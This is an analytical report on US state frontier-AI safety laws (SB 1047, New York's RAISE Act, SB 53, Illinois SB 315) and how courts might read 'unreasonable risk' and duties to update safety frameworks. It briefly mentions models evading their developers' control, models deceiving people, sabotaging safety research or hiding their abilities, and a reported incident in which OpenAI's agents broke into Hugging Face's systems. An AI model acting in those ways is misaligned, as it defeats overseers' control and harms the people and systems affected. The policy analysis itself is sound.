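Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their test results under rules they had written themselves. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Both bills would have banned a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, even if its own framework allowed the release. Neither ban is in force, because California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and New York removed the ban from the RAISE Act in 2026.

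### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as expensive fine-tuned versions of them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its definition of critical harm required "mass casualties", which the bill left undefined, whereas later bills used a figure of 100 people. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and for crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, $500 million in damage was enough.

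Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety framework with protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The framework had to set out a testing procedure, explain how it dealt with later modifications of the model, and state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

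Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It then had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Release was banned only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm, so a developer with good safeguards could lawfully release a model it had found capable of one.

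The ban itself did not mention reasonable care. It depended on whether the risk existed, so a developer that tested carefully and still missed a serious danger could have broken the ban despite meeting its duty of care. A court might have avoided that result by judging the risk on what the developer could have known at the time, as negligence law usually does, but the bill did not settle whether it should.

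The developer had to review its framework every year, taking account of changes in the model's capabilities and in industry practice, and modify it "if necessary". A separate clause required it to re-evaluate its procedures, policies, protections and safeguards annually. Neither clause specified a test result that would require an earlier review.

The bill did, however, require each developer to send the attorney general a yearly statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, assessing the risk that following its own framework would not be enough to prevent critical harm. A developer whose tests had exposed a gap in its procedures would have had to acknowledge the gap in the statement, and would have found it awkward to explain why it had not changed the framework. An outside auditor would also have checked compliance each year from 2026.

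The attorney general could seek a civil penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums were $100 million and $300 million. For other violations, the main remedy was a court order.

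### The veto and the sponsors' reply

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

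Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might have to act without Congress. He did not object to the words "unreasonable risk" or cite vagueness as a reason for his veto.

Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced the bill, replied that nobody could enforce the industry's voluntary commitments and that they seldom served the public well. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he also rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and regretted that the governor had not offered his criticisms while the bill could still be amended. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three groups that sponsored the bill, called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might emerge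 quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, blamed the influence of a wealthy industry.

Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law based on measured risk could cover a dangerous small model and exempt harmless uses of a large one. But someone would first have to measure every model's risk, which a computing threshold makes unnecessary. Newsom was right that the bill would not have covered small models, because although a state agency could have changed the computing threshold each year from 2027, the $100 million cost condition was fixed except for inflation. His point about high-risk settings is weaker, because a model can help someone make a weapon through an ordinary chat window. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models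 by computing power.

### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's act exists in three versions. *A. 6453* is the text introduced in the New York State Legislature in early 2025. The legislature passed the second version, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), numbered S6953B, in June of that year. The 2026 amendment, *S. 8828*, repeals that text and replaces it with a new one from 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June text in December 2025 after negotiating the amendment with lawmakers.

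| | As introduced | As passed in June 2025 | As amended, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| What tests must cover | Misuse, modification, combination with other software, creation of another model | The same, plus added computing power and evasion of control | No list |
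| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Same | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Yearly review | Modify "if necessary" | Same | Update "as appropriate" |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

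The 100-person figure stayed the same from introduction to passage, but the legislature made it harder to attribute a harm to the developer. Both versions required the harm to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model's own conduct that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. The bill as introduced covered such conduct with "limited human intervention", but the version that passed required "no meaningful human intervention", which excludes attacks in which a hacker directs the model.

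A bigger change concerned harm that another person inflicts with the model's help. The bill as introduced attributed that harm to the developer if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed did so only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

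Suppose a model triples the chance of a biological attack, from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The attack is then substantially more likely, but few people would call it a probable consequence of releasing the model. A strict reading of "probable" would therefore exclude much of the misuse that the trials with volunteers were designed to measure. A court might have read the word more loosely to avoid that result, because the act expressly listed biological weapons.

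The amendment replaces critical harm with catastrophic risk and lowers the casualty figure to more than 50. The new definition also covers a model evading its developer's or user's control, and explicitly names cyberattacks. It is narrower in other respects, because the harm must arise from a single incident, a model's help with a weapon must be "expert-level", and a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage.

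The legislature strengthened the bill's testing requirements before passing it. Both early versions required the framework to describe in detail how the developer would test for unreasonable risk and for the four routes in the table. Creating another model includes training a new model on an existing one's outputs. The version that passed treated the new model as a frontier model too if its compute cost exceeded $5 million.

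As introduced, the bill would have required developers to look for uses and changes that would "produce critical risk", a term it never defined. The version that passed referred to anything that would "increase the risk of critical harm", which is a lower and clearer standard. It also added the possibility that a model might become more dangerous when run with more computing power, which matters for hacking tests because a longer run gives the model more attempts. The amendment doesn't list these possibilities. It requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, but the developer need not test for any of these possibilities unless its framework promises to.

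A developer would have had to keep records of its tests and results for as long as it deployed the model plus five years, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. It would not have had to publish them. The records would have mattered most if the attorney general had sued over an unreasonable risk, because they would have been central evidence and an expert witness could have used them to rerun the tests. Under the amendment, large developers must publish summaries with each release, which gives the public more information but not enough to repeat a test.

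Both early versions used the same words to bar a large developer from deploying a model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for development, evaluation and legal compliance. A company could therefore have broken the ban by letting a dangerous model run its ordinary business systems, even if it sold access to no one. The amendment defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. The developer's framework covers internal use instead, and a new duty requires the developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

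The yearly review clause comes closest to a duty to amend. In the June 2025 version, the developer had to review its framework "to account for any changes to the capabilities" of its models and to industry practice, and to modify it if necessary. So if a test revealed a new capability, the developer had to account for it in the next review. The developer could still conclude that no change was needed, but a court can judge whether a change was "necessary", and the attorney general could have argued that the developer had failed to make a necessary change.

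The amended act keeps the yearly review but drops the reference to capabilities. "As appropriate" also leaves more to the developer's judgement than "if necessary", though neither phrase is defined. A developer's obligations after a troubling test result now depend largely on what it promised in its framework, an approach New York copied from California.

The amendments also weaken the attorney general's remedies. The June 2025 version provided for penalties and for injunctions, the remedy that can stop a release. The amended article provides only for monetary penalties, at a tenth of the earlier amounts. For any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing, those earlier flat amounts were already lower than the percentage-based penalties first proposed.

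MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the outcome as largely California's text with several important RAISE provisions preserved. The amendment also added some public oversight that neither earlier version had. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports, and it may issue rules and consider further reporting requirements. But it cannot declare a model's risk unreasonable, because the law no longer contains that standard.

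### Minnesota's copy of the older wording

The Minnesota Legislature's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* (2026), bill HF 4532, keeps the older wording, including the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk, the list of what tests must cover and the requirement for records detailed enough to replicate the tests. But it sets a much lower threshold for harm: death or serious injury to 25 people, mental injury to 25 people, or $1 million in damage, which is a thousandth of New York's figure. It also omits New York's conditions on harm that another person inflicts.

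With those figures, an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" could be the risk that an AI agent commits a single large fraud. The maximum penalty for a first violation stays at $10 million, ten times the minimum damage that would qualify. Unlike New York's versions, the bill also lets injured people sue, but the clause mistakenly refers to violations of "this section", the enforcement section, which imposes no duties on developers. A defendant would raise this error, though a court would probably overlook it.

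HF 4532 has not become law. track.mn's *HF4532* lists only the bill's introduction on 23 March 2026 and its referral to the House commerce committee. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4509* (2026), the official record of the matching Senate bill, shows no action after a senator joined as co-author on 7 April. The regular session ended in May, so supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

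### How a court might read "unreasonable"

No court has interpreted any of these texts, and none of them sets a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. A judge would probably begin with negligence law and the Hand formula. New York's June 2025 text supported that approach because it attributed another person's attack to the developer only if the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

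SB 1047 gave more guidance on how to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. A court could consider the quality of the developer's framework, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the frameworks of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. Under the bill, these factors were "relevant but not conclusive".

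That last phrase matters when comparing a developer with others, because a whole industry can be careless. Judge Hand had dealt with this in 1932, in a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few of their competitors supplied radios either. He held the owners responsible anyway, reasoning that an entire trade may be slow to adopt an available precaution. Similarly, an AI developer could not defend a weak biological test merely by showing that its rivals' tests were just as weak.

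The cost side is harder to apply to a ban on release than to a safeguard. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 million, and releasing it would bring the public $500 million in benefits. A judge who simply compared the expected loss with the benefits would allow the release unless the chance of that damage reached 1 in 2. If the law is read this way, the ban would almost never apply to a useful model whose potential damage is at the lower end of critical harm.

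There are two ways to avoid such a permissive result. First, the proper comparison is between releasing the model with an available safeguard and releasing it without. If a $500,000 safeguard would remove most of the danger, omitting it is unreasonable, however valuable the model. Second, a judge might refuse to weigh commercial benefits against a large number of deaths on equal terms. Neither bill settled whether benefits counted at all, so a developer and an attorney general could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about whether the release was lawful.

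### The benzene decision

The US Supreme Court came closer to giving numbers in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The court rejected the new limit. Four of the five justices in the majority, in an opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that OSHA must first find that the existing level posed a "significant" risk that a stricter limit could reduce.

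Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be a significant risk. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could lean towards overprotection if reputable scientific opinion supported its assumptions. OSHA later produced the estimates and in 1987 imposed the same limit of 1 part per million.

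The decision shows that a court can require a finding about the size of a risk without fixing a precise threshold, and that a regulator can satisfy such a requirement with imperfect evidence. But the two examples differ by a factor of a million. The AI developer in the earlier worked example could not tell whether its risk was 1 in 1,000, which is at the top of the range between them, or 1 in 40,000, which is inside it.

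Stevens's numbers also describe the chance that one exposed person would die, whereas the AI bills concern the chance of one event that harms many people. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will enable an attack that kills 100 people in the United States. The expected number of deaths is 0.1, which, spread over about 340 million people, gives each person a risk of roughly 1 in 3.4 billion. That is below the level Stevens called clearly insignificant, but the chance of the attack is still 1 in 1,000. A court that borrowed his numbers without noticing this difference could find the same model's risk significant or insignificant, depending on which probability it used.

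"Significant" also means something different from "unreasonable". It describes how large a risk is, and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to balance costs against benefits when setting limits for toxic substances. Negligence law, by contrast, considers the cost of prevention when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. Finally, OSHA could study workers who had breathed benzene for years, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

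### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) determines that a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" of injury to health or the environment, it must issue a rule to deal with that risk. It can choose measures ranging from warning labels to a complete ban.

The history of the Toxic Substances Control Act shows how much depends on whether "unreasonable" takes account of cost. Under the original text, the EPA had to weigh costs and choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after about ten years of work, it banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the EPA had neither shown that milder measures would be inadequate nor properly justified the costs. For decades afterwards, the agency made little use of its power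 to restrict chemicals under the act.

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost. If it is, the agency must restrict the chemical enough to eliminate the unreasonable risk, and it considers cost only when choosing between measures. In 2024 the EPA used the amended act to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States.

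The phrase "unreasonable risk" therefore supported two quite different tests under one statute, and changing from one to the other took an amendment. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act contained no comparable instruction. An agency can also give the phrase some numerical content when the statute sets no number. For cancer risks to workers, the EPA has used 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark, though it doesn't treat the figure as a strict cut-off.

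The comparison fails because the EPA judges other companies' chemicals, while under the AI bills the developer would have judged its own model, with money at stake in the answer. The EPA can also order companies to run tests, and it takes public comments before it decides. Under the bills, the state would have become involved mainly by suing. The EPA's risk evaluations generally leave out intentional misuse, which is the main worry with biological weapons and hacking. When the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical, but the finding doesn't oblige the manufacturer to change how it tests the next one. A duty to amend a safety framework would require a developer to change how it tests its next model.

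### Is the standard too vague to follow?

Opponents of this kind of law argue that a developer cannot obey a standard whose meaning it will learn only in court. The Claude Opus 4 trial, whose result fell just inside Anthropic's own limit, illustrates the difficulty. A company that released such a model under the June 2025 RAISE Act would have had to guess how a court would later judge the same result, perhaps after a disaster had made the risk look obvious, and it faced a penalty of up to $10 million if it guessed wrong. This uncertainty might have led a cautious company to withhold a useful and fairly safe model, or a bold one to decide that almost anything was reasonable.

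Defenders reply that negligence law has always worked this way. Surgeons, bridge engineers and drivers all owe reasonable care, and no statute quantifies it. American companies also already apply the phrase "unreasonable risk" to their own products. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to notify a federal commission immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company's own evidence triggers this legal duty, much as an AI developer's test results would have done, though the duty is to report.

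The vagueness objection is probably weak as a constitutional argument. The Supreme Court has long tolerated more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law, and SB 1047 and the RAISE Act imposed civil penalties. In 2015, the court struck down part of a criminal sentencing law for vagueness because judges had to estimate the risk posed by an imagined "ordinary" version of a crime. The court distinguished that law from those that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A ban on releasing a particular model is closer to those laws, although a judge would still have to imagine what strangers might do with the model.

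In practice, the objection is stronger than the comparison with negligence suggests. Drivers know roughly what reasonable care means because courts have decided a huge number of car accident cases. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, the harms in question should be extremely rare, and in New York only the attorney general could have sued, so precedents would have accumulated very slowly. Private lawsuits of the kind Minnesota's bill proposes would produce more precedents, but developers would also face more litigation.

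Putting a number in the statute would not solve the problem either. If a law banned release above a 1 in 10,000 chance of critical harm, developers and prosecutors would argue about the estimate instead of the meaning of "unreasonable", and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Official guidance seems a better remedy. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks by 2027 and every year after, and developers would have had to consider it. The guidance might have described what a sound biological test includes, or which results normally call for more safeguards. The June 2025 RAISE Act provided for no such guidance. The amended act does create an office that can write rules, but the legislature had by then removed the unreasonable-risk standard, which most needed explaining.

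The vaguest words in these texts' duty to amend are "if necessary". Courts have interpreted "unreasonable" in generations of negligence cases, but a court would have had to work out for itself when a change to a safety framework becomes necessary. A New York court could have started with the June 2025 text's definition of the framework as one whose protections would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if the developer carried them out successfully. In the earlier example, the developer's framework scheduled the biological test too late. The attorney general could have argued that the framework no longer met that definition, and that the developer had to change the testing schedule at its next yearly review.

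## Developer-written update criteria in California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315

California's SB 53 mostly lets developers decide whether a test result makes a change to their safety frameworks necessary, but it obliges them to keep their own promises. If a developer's framework promises an update after a certain test result, the developer is legally required to make one. Without such a promise, it has only a loose duty to review the framework once a year. Under the June 2025 RAISE Act, by contrast, a court could have decided that a test result made a change necessary.

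SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Illinois copied most of it into SB 315 and added a yearly outside audit that begins in 2028. New York also copied most of SB 53 into its amended RAISE Act.

### What section 22757.12 requires

The main duties are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduce in the same words. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics.

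The developer may set several tiers of thresholds. It must explain how it applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments" and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also describe how it revisits and updates the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates".

Because the section says "any" criteria, a developer that has none apparently doesn't have to include them. The word "approaches" is just as loose. The section requires a description but lets the company choose the tests, scores and findings, so no test result by itself forces an amendment. The words "comply with" legally bind the developer to whatever it wrote.

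The yearly review is a separate duty and requires updates only "as appropriate". Inside Global Tech (2025), a law-firm blog, overstates it as a duty to review and update the framework annually. A developer can review the framework and decide that nothing needs changing. It doesn't have to publish the review or its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether an unchanged framework was reviewed carefully or not at all.

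The section sets no standard for the justification that must accompany a material modification, and the 30 days for publishing both run from the modification, not from the test that prompted it. Suppose a company wants to release a model on 10 June, but its framework would not allow it. The company could rewrite the framework on 9 June, release the model the next day, and publish the rewrite and its reasons on 9 July. The attorney general might argue that the published framework is the binding one, because the law requires the developer to publish the same document it must comply with. Under that reading, which no court has ruled on, the company would have to publish the rewrite before releasing the model.

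The update provision also requires the framework to explain how the developer decides whether a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new public report on its risks. A dispute with Google in February 2026 shows why such judgements matter. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. Google's framework promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google then updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

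When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further evaluations it had carried out confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. A higher reasoning score is weak evidence of biological or cyber danger, but a score that more than doubled is hard to see as an immaterial increase in performance. Under a self-written standard, though, Google decides first whether an increase is material, and anyone who disagrees has to persuade the attorney general to act.

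### Catastrophic risk and its exclusions

The thresholds, assessments and summaries that SB 53 requires all concern catastrophic risk, so whatever falls outside that term largely falls outside the act. The definition, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

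- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some large harms. If a criminal gang directs a model through every step of a ransomware attack, humans are overseeing the conduct, so the attack doesn't meet the second condition however much damage it does. The phrase "single incident" may also exclude a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, totaling $2 billion.

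The act then lists three exclusions. The first, for publicly accessible information, applies only if the other source is not a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. The exclusion also mentions only information. A model's advice on why a user's experiment failed probably doesn't exist elsewhere in similar form, even if every fact in it comes from a textbook.

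The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer might rely on the third exclusion if attackers used its model to write a routine email while a separate program did the hacking.

### Two clauses and one test result

Suppose two large developers run the same biological test and get the same result. On 1 March 2027, each concludes that its model can significantly help people with basic training to make a biological weapon, which crosses the capability threshold in its framework. The first developer wrote in its framework, "If a model crosses a capability threshold, we will update this framework within 60 days." The second wrote, "If a model crosses a capability threshold, we may update this framework as appropriate." On 1 May,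 neither developer has updated its framework.

The attorney general needs three documents to make a case against the first developer: the published framework, the internal record of the finding, and the framework as it stood on 1 May. The developer failed to comply with its framework because it missed the 30 April deadline for an update, so nobody has to testify about whether an update would have been wise.

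The same documents would not prove a violation by the second developer, because "may" permits it to do nothing. The attorney general would have to rely on the yearly review and argue that an update had become "appropriate". The developer's experts would disagree with the state's, and the review might not be due yet.

| What the developer did | "Will update within 60 days" | "May update as appropriate" |
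|---|---|---|
| Left the framework unchanged after 30 April | Breach, provable from the dates | No breach of the clause |
| Changed one minor sentence on 29 April | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Decided that the model had not crossed the threshold | No duty, unless the state can disprove the finding | No duty |
| Made a material change and published it 45 days later | Breach of the 30-day rule | Breach of the 30-day rule |
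| Announced an update that it had not made | False statement, and a breach after 30 April | False statement |

The first clause is much easier to enforce, but it requires an update without specifying what the update must address, so the developer could correct a typo and claim to have complied. A better clause would commit the developer to revising the tests and safeguards for the capability in question.

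The clause also depends on the developer's own finding about its model. It applies once a model "crosses" the threshold, so an unclear result like that of Claude Opus 4 would not start the 60 days. Adding "or if we cannot rule out that it has" would cover unclear results, but the company would still have an interest in a favourable finding. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

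Finally, the developer can remove the clause. Deleting it on day 59 would itself be an update, at least on a literal reading, though a court might well reject that reading as too cynical. A developer that deleted the clause before running the test would not need to rely on that reading. It would only have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A self-written trigger is therefore binding only while the developer leaves it in place, and the main deterrent to removing it is the embarrassment of having to explain the removal in public.

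### False statements, internal use and penalties

The rules against false statements are stricter, and a developer cannot rewrite them. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is implementing or complying with its framework. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim can still break the law.

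These rules partly protect the finding that a self-written trigger depends on. If the second developer in the example released its model and wrote in the required summary that the model was below the biological threshold, it would be misstating its own conclusion. A developer whose framework says it "may update as appropriate" does not have to amend the framework, but it must still be truthful about the result.

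A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An enforcer with a reason to ask for the two versions can therefore compare them later.

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. To cover that period, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. They let the state learn of a worrying result before the public does, but the quality of the underlying test would be hard to judge from a summary alone.

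Gallagher argues that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation does little to deter companies as large as Anthropic, whose revenue, by Gallagher's figures, was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A public finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules might cost it more than the fine, especially with business customers.

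The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation but raises the maximum to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a false statement, skips the audit, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework.

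The yearly review is missing from that list. If a developer skipped it, the attorney general would probably have to show that the developer had promised a review in its framework. That would be easy if the framework said "we will review this document every January" and harder if it said "we revisit this document periodically". California's list is the same apart from the audit. The yearly review is the only duty to revisit the framework that the statutes impose directly, but in both states enforcing it may depend on how the developer worded the framework.

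### What Illinois adds from 2028

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The operative sections of the enacted text match those of the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version that includes amendments from the chamber where the bill began. The act's definition of catastrophic risk, ten framework topics, yearly review and 30-day rule all follow those in California's SB 53.

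From 1 January 2027, the Illinois act requires a large developer to file a yearly disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of running the act. The duties to have a framework and undergo a yearly audit begin on 1 January 2028, but a developer that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days to meet the audit requirement. An auditor starting in January 2028 would find almost no history of compliance with the Illinois act, but by then most of these companies should have had two years of practice under California's.

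The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. This access is an important improvement on California's law because the auditor can see the internal record of a test and check when the developer reached its conclusion.

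The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the framework, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

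In the two-clause example, an Illinois auditor would compare the date of the finding with the date of the update and report the first developer's missed deadline as a deviation. The auditor would report no deviation by the second developer unless that developer had skipped its yearly review or broken some other promise.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, which does not require adequate thresholds. Suppose a framework treated a model as dangerous only if it could guide a complete novice through every step of building a nuclear weapon. A developer that tested for this, applied the safeguards it had promised and published the required documents could pass the audit while releasing a model that gave expert help with biological weapons. The auditor may recommend improvements, but only to how the developer ensures compliance. The federal FRONTIER Act includes audits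 that also examine whether the safety measures are good enough.

An auditor could still assess indirectly whether a test is adequate. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices. If the developer promises to follow a standard that specifies what a sound biological test includes, the auditor can check the developer's test against that standard, though the developer would have chosen the standard and worded the promise.

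California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, but it does not require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, and sets rules for their independence. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-recognised verification organisations. An audit can help a company limit its liability for harm, so some developers may choose to have one.

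### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the company's framework (Fortune, 2026). High is one level below Critical, the rating Astra later received.

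OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, where it wrote that it was treating the model as High and activating the associated safeguards, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted because it had not ruled out the capability.

OpenAI did add safeguards against misuse. According to its *Cyber Safety*, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cyber abilities. The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for a High cyber rating and that OpenAI had apparently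 released the model without them.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

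The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. Gallagher writes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, and that OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

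OpenAI's position has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI drafted the framework, and courts often read an unclear text against the party that wrote it, though that rule comes from contract law and might not apply to a regulatory document. Second, OpenAI put its narrower reading in the model's safety report without first amending the framework. OpenAI did not have to publish anything if that reading only explained the old rule, but if it removed a safeguard the old rule required, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework with a justification.

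The good-faith exception covers only statements. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed its reading of the framework, the exception could excuse its public claim to be complying with SB 53, but not a failure to comply with the framework itself. If a court found that the framework required the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI would still be in violation, though its sincerity might reduce the penalty.

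No court has ruled on any of this. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation in February, and had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. Outsiders could still make a specific accusation within days of the release because the law required OpenAI to publish its rules and a summary of its results. They could not see the evidence that would settle the accusation, such as the autonomy tests or the safety group's deliberations, and SB 53 does not require an outside auditor with access to it.

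### The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

At the end of September, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company over the incident on 16 November.

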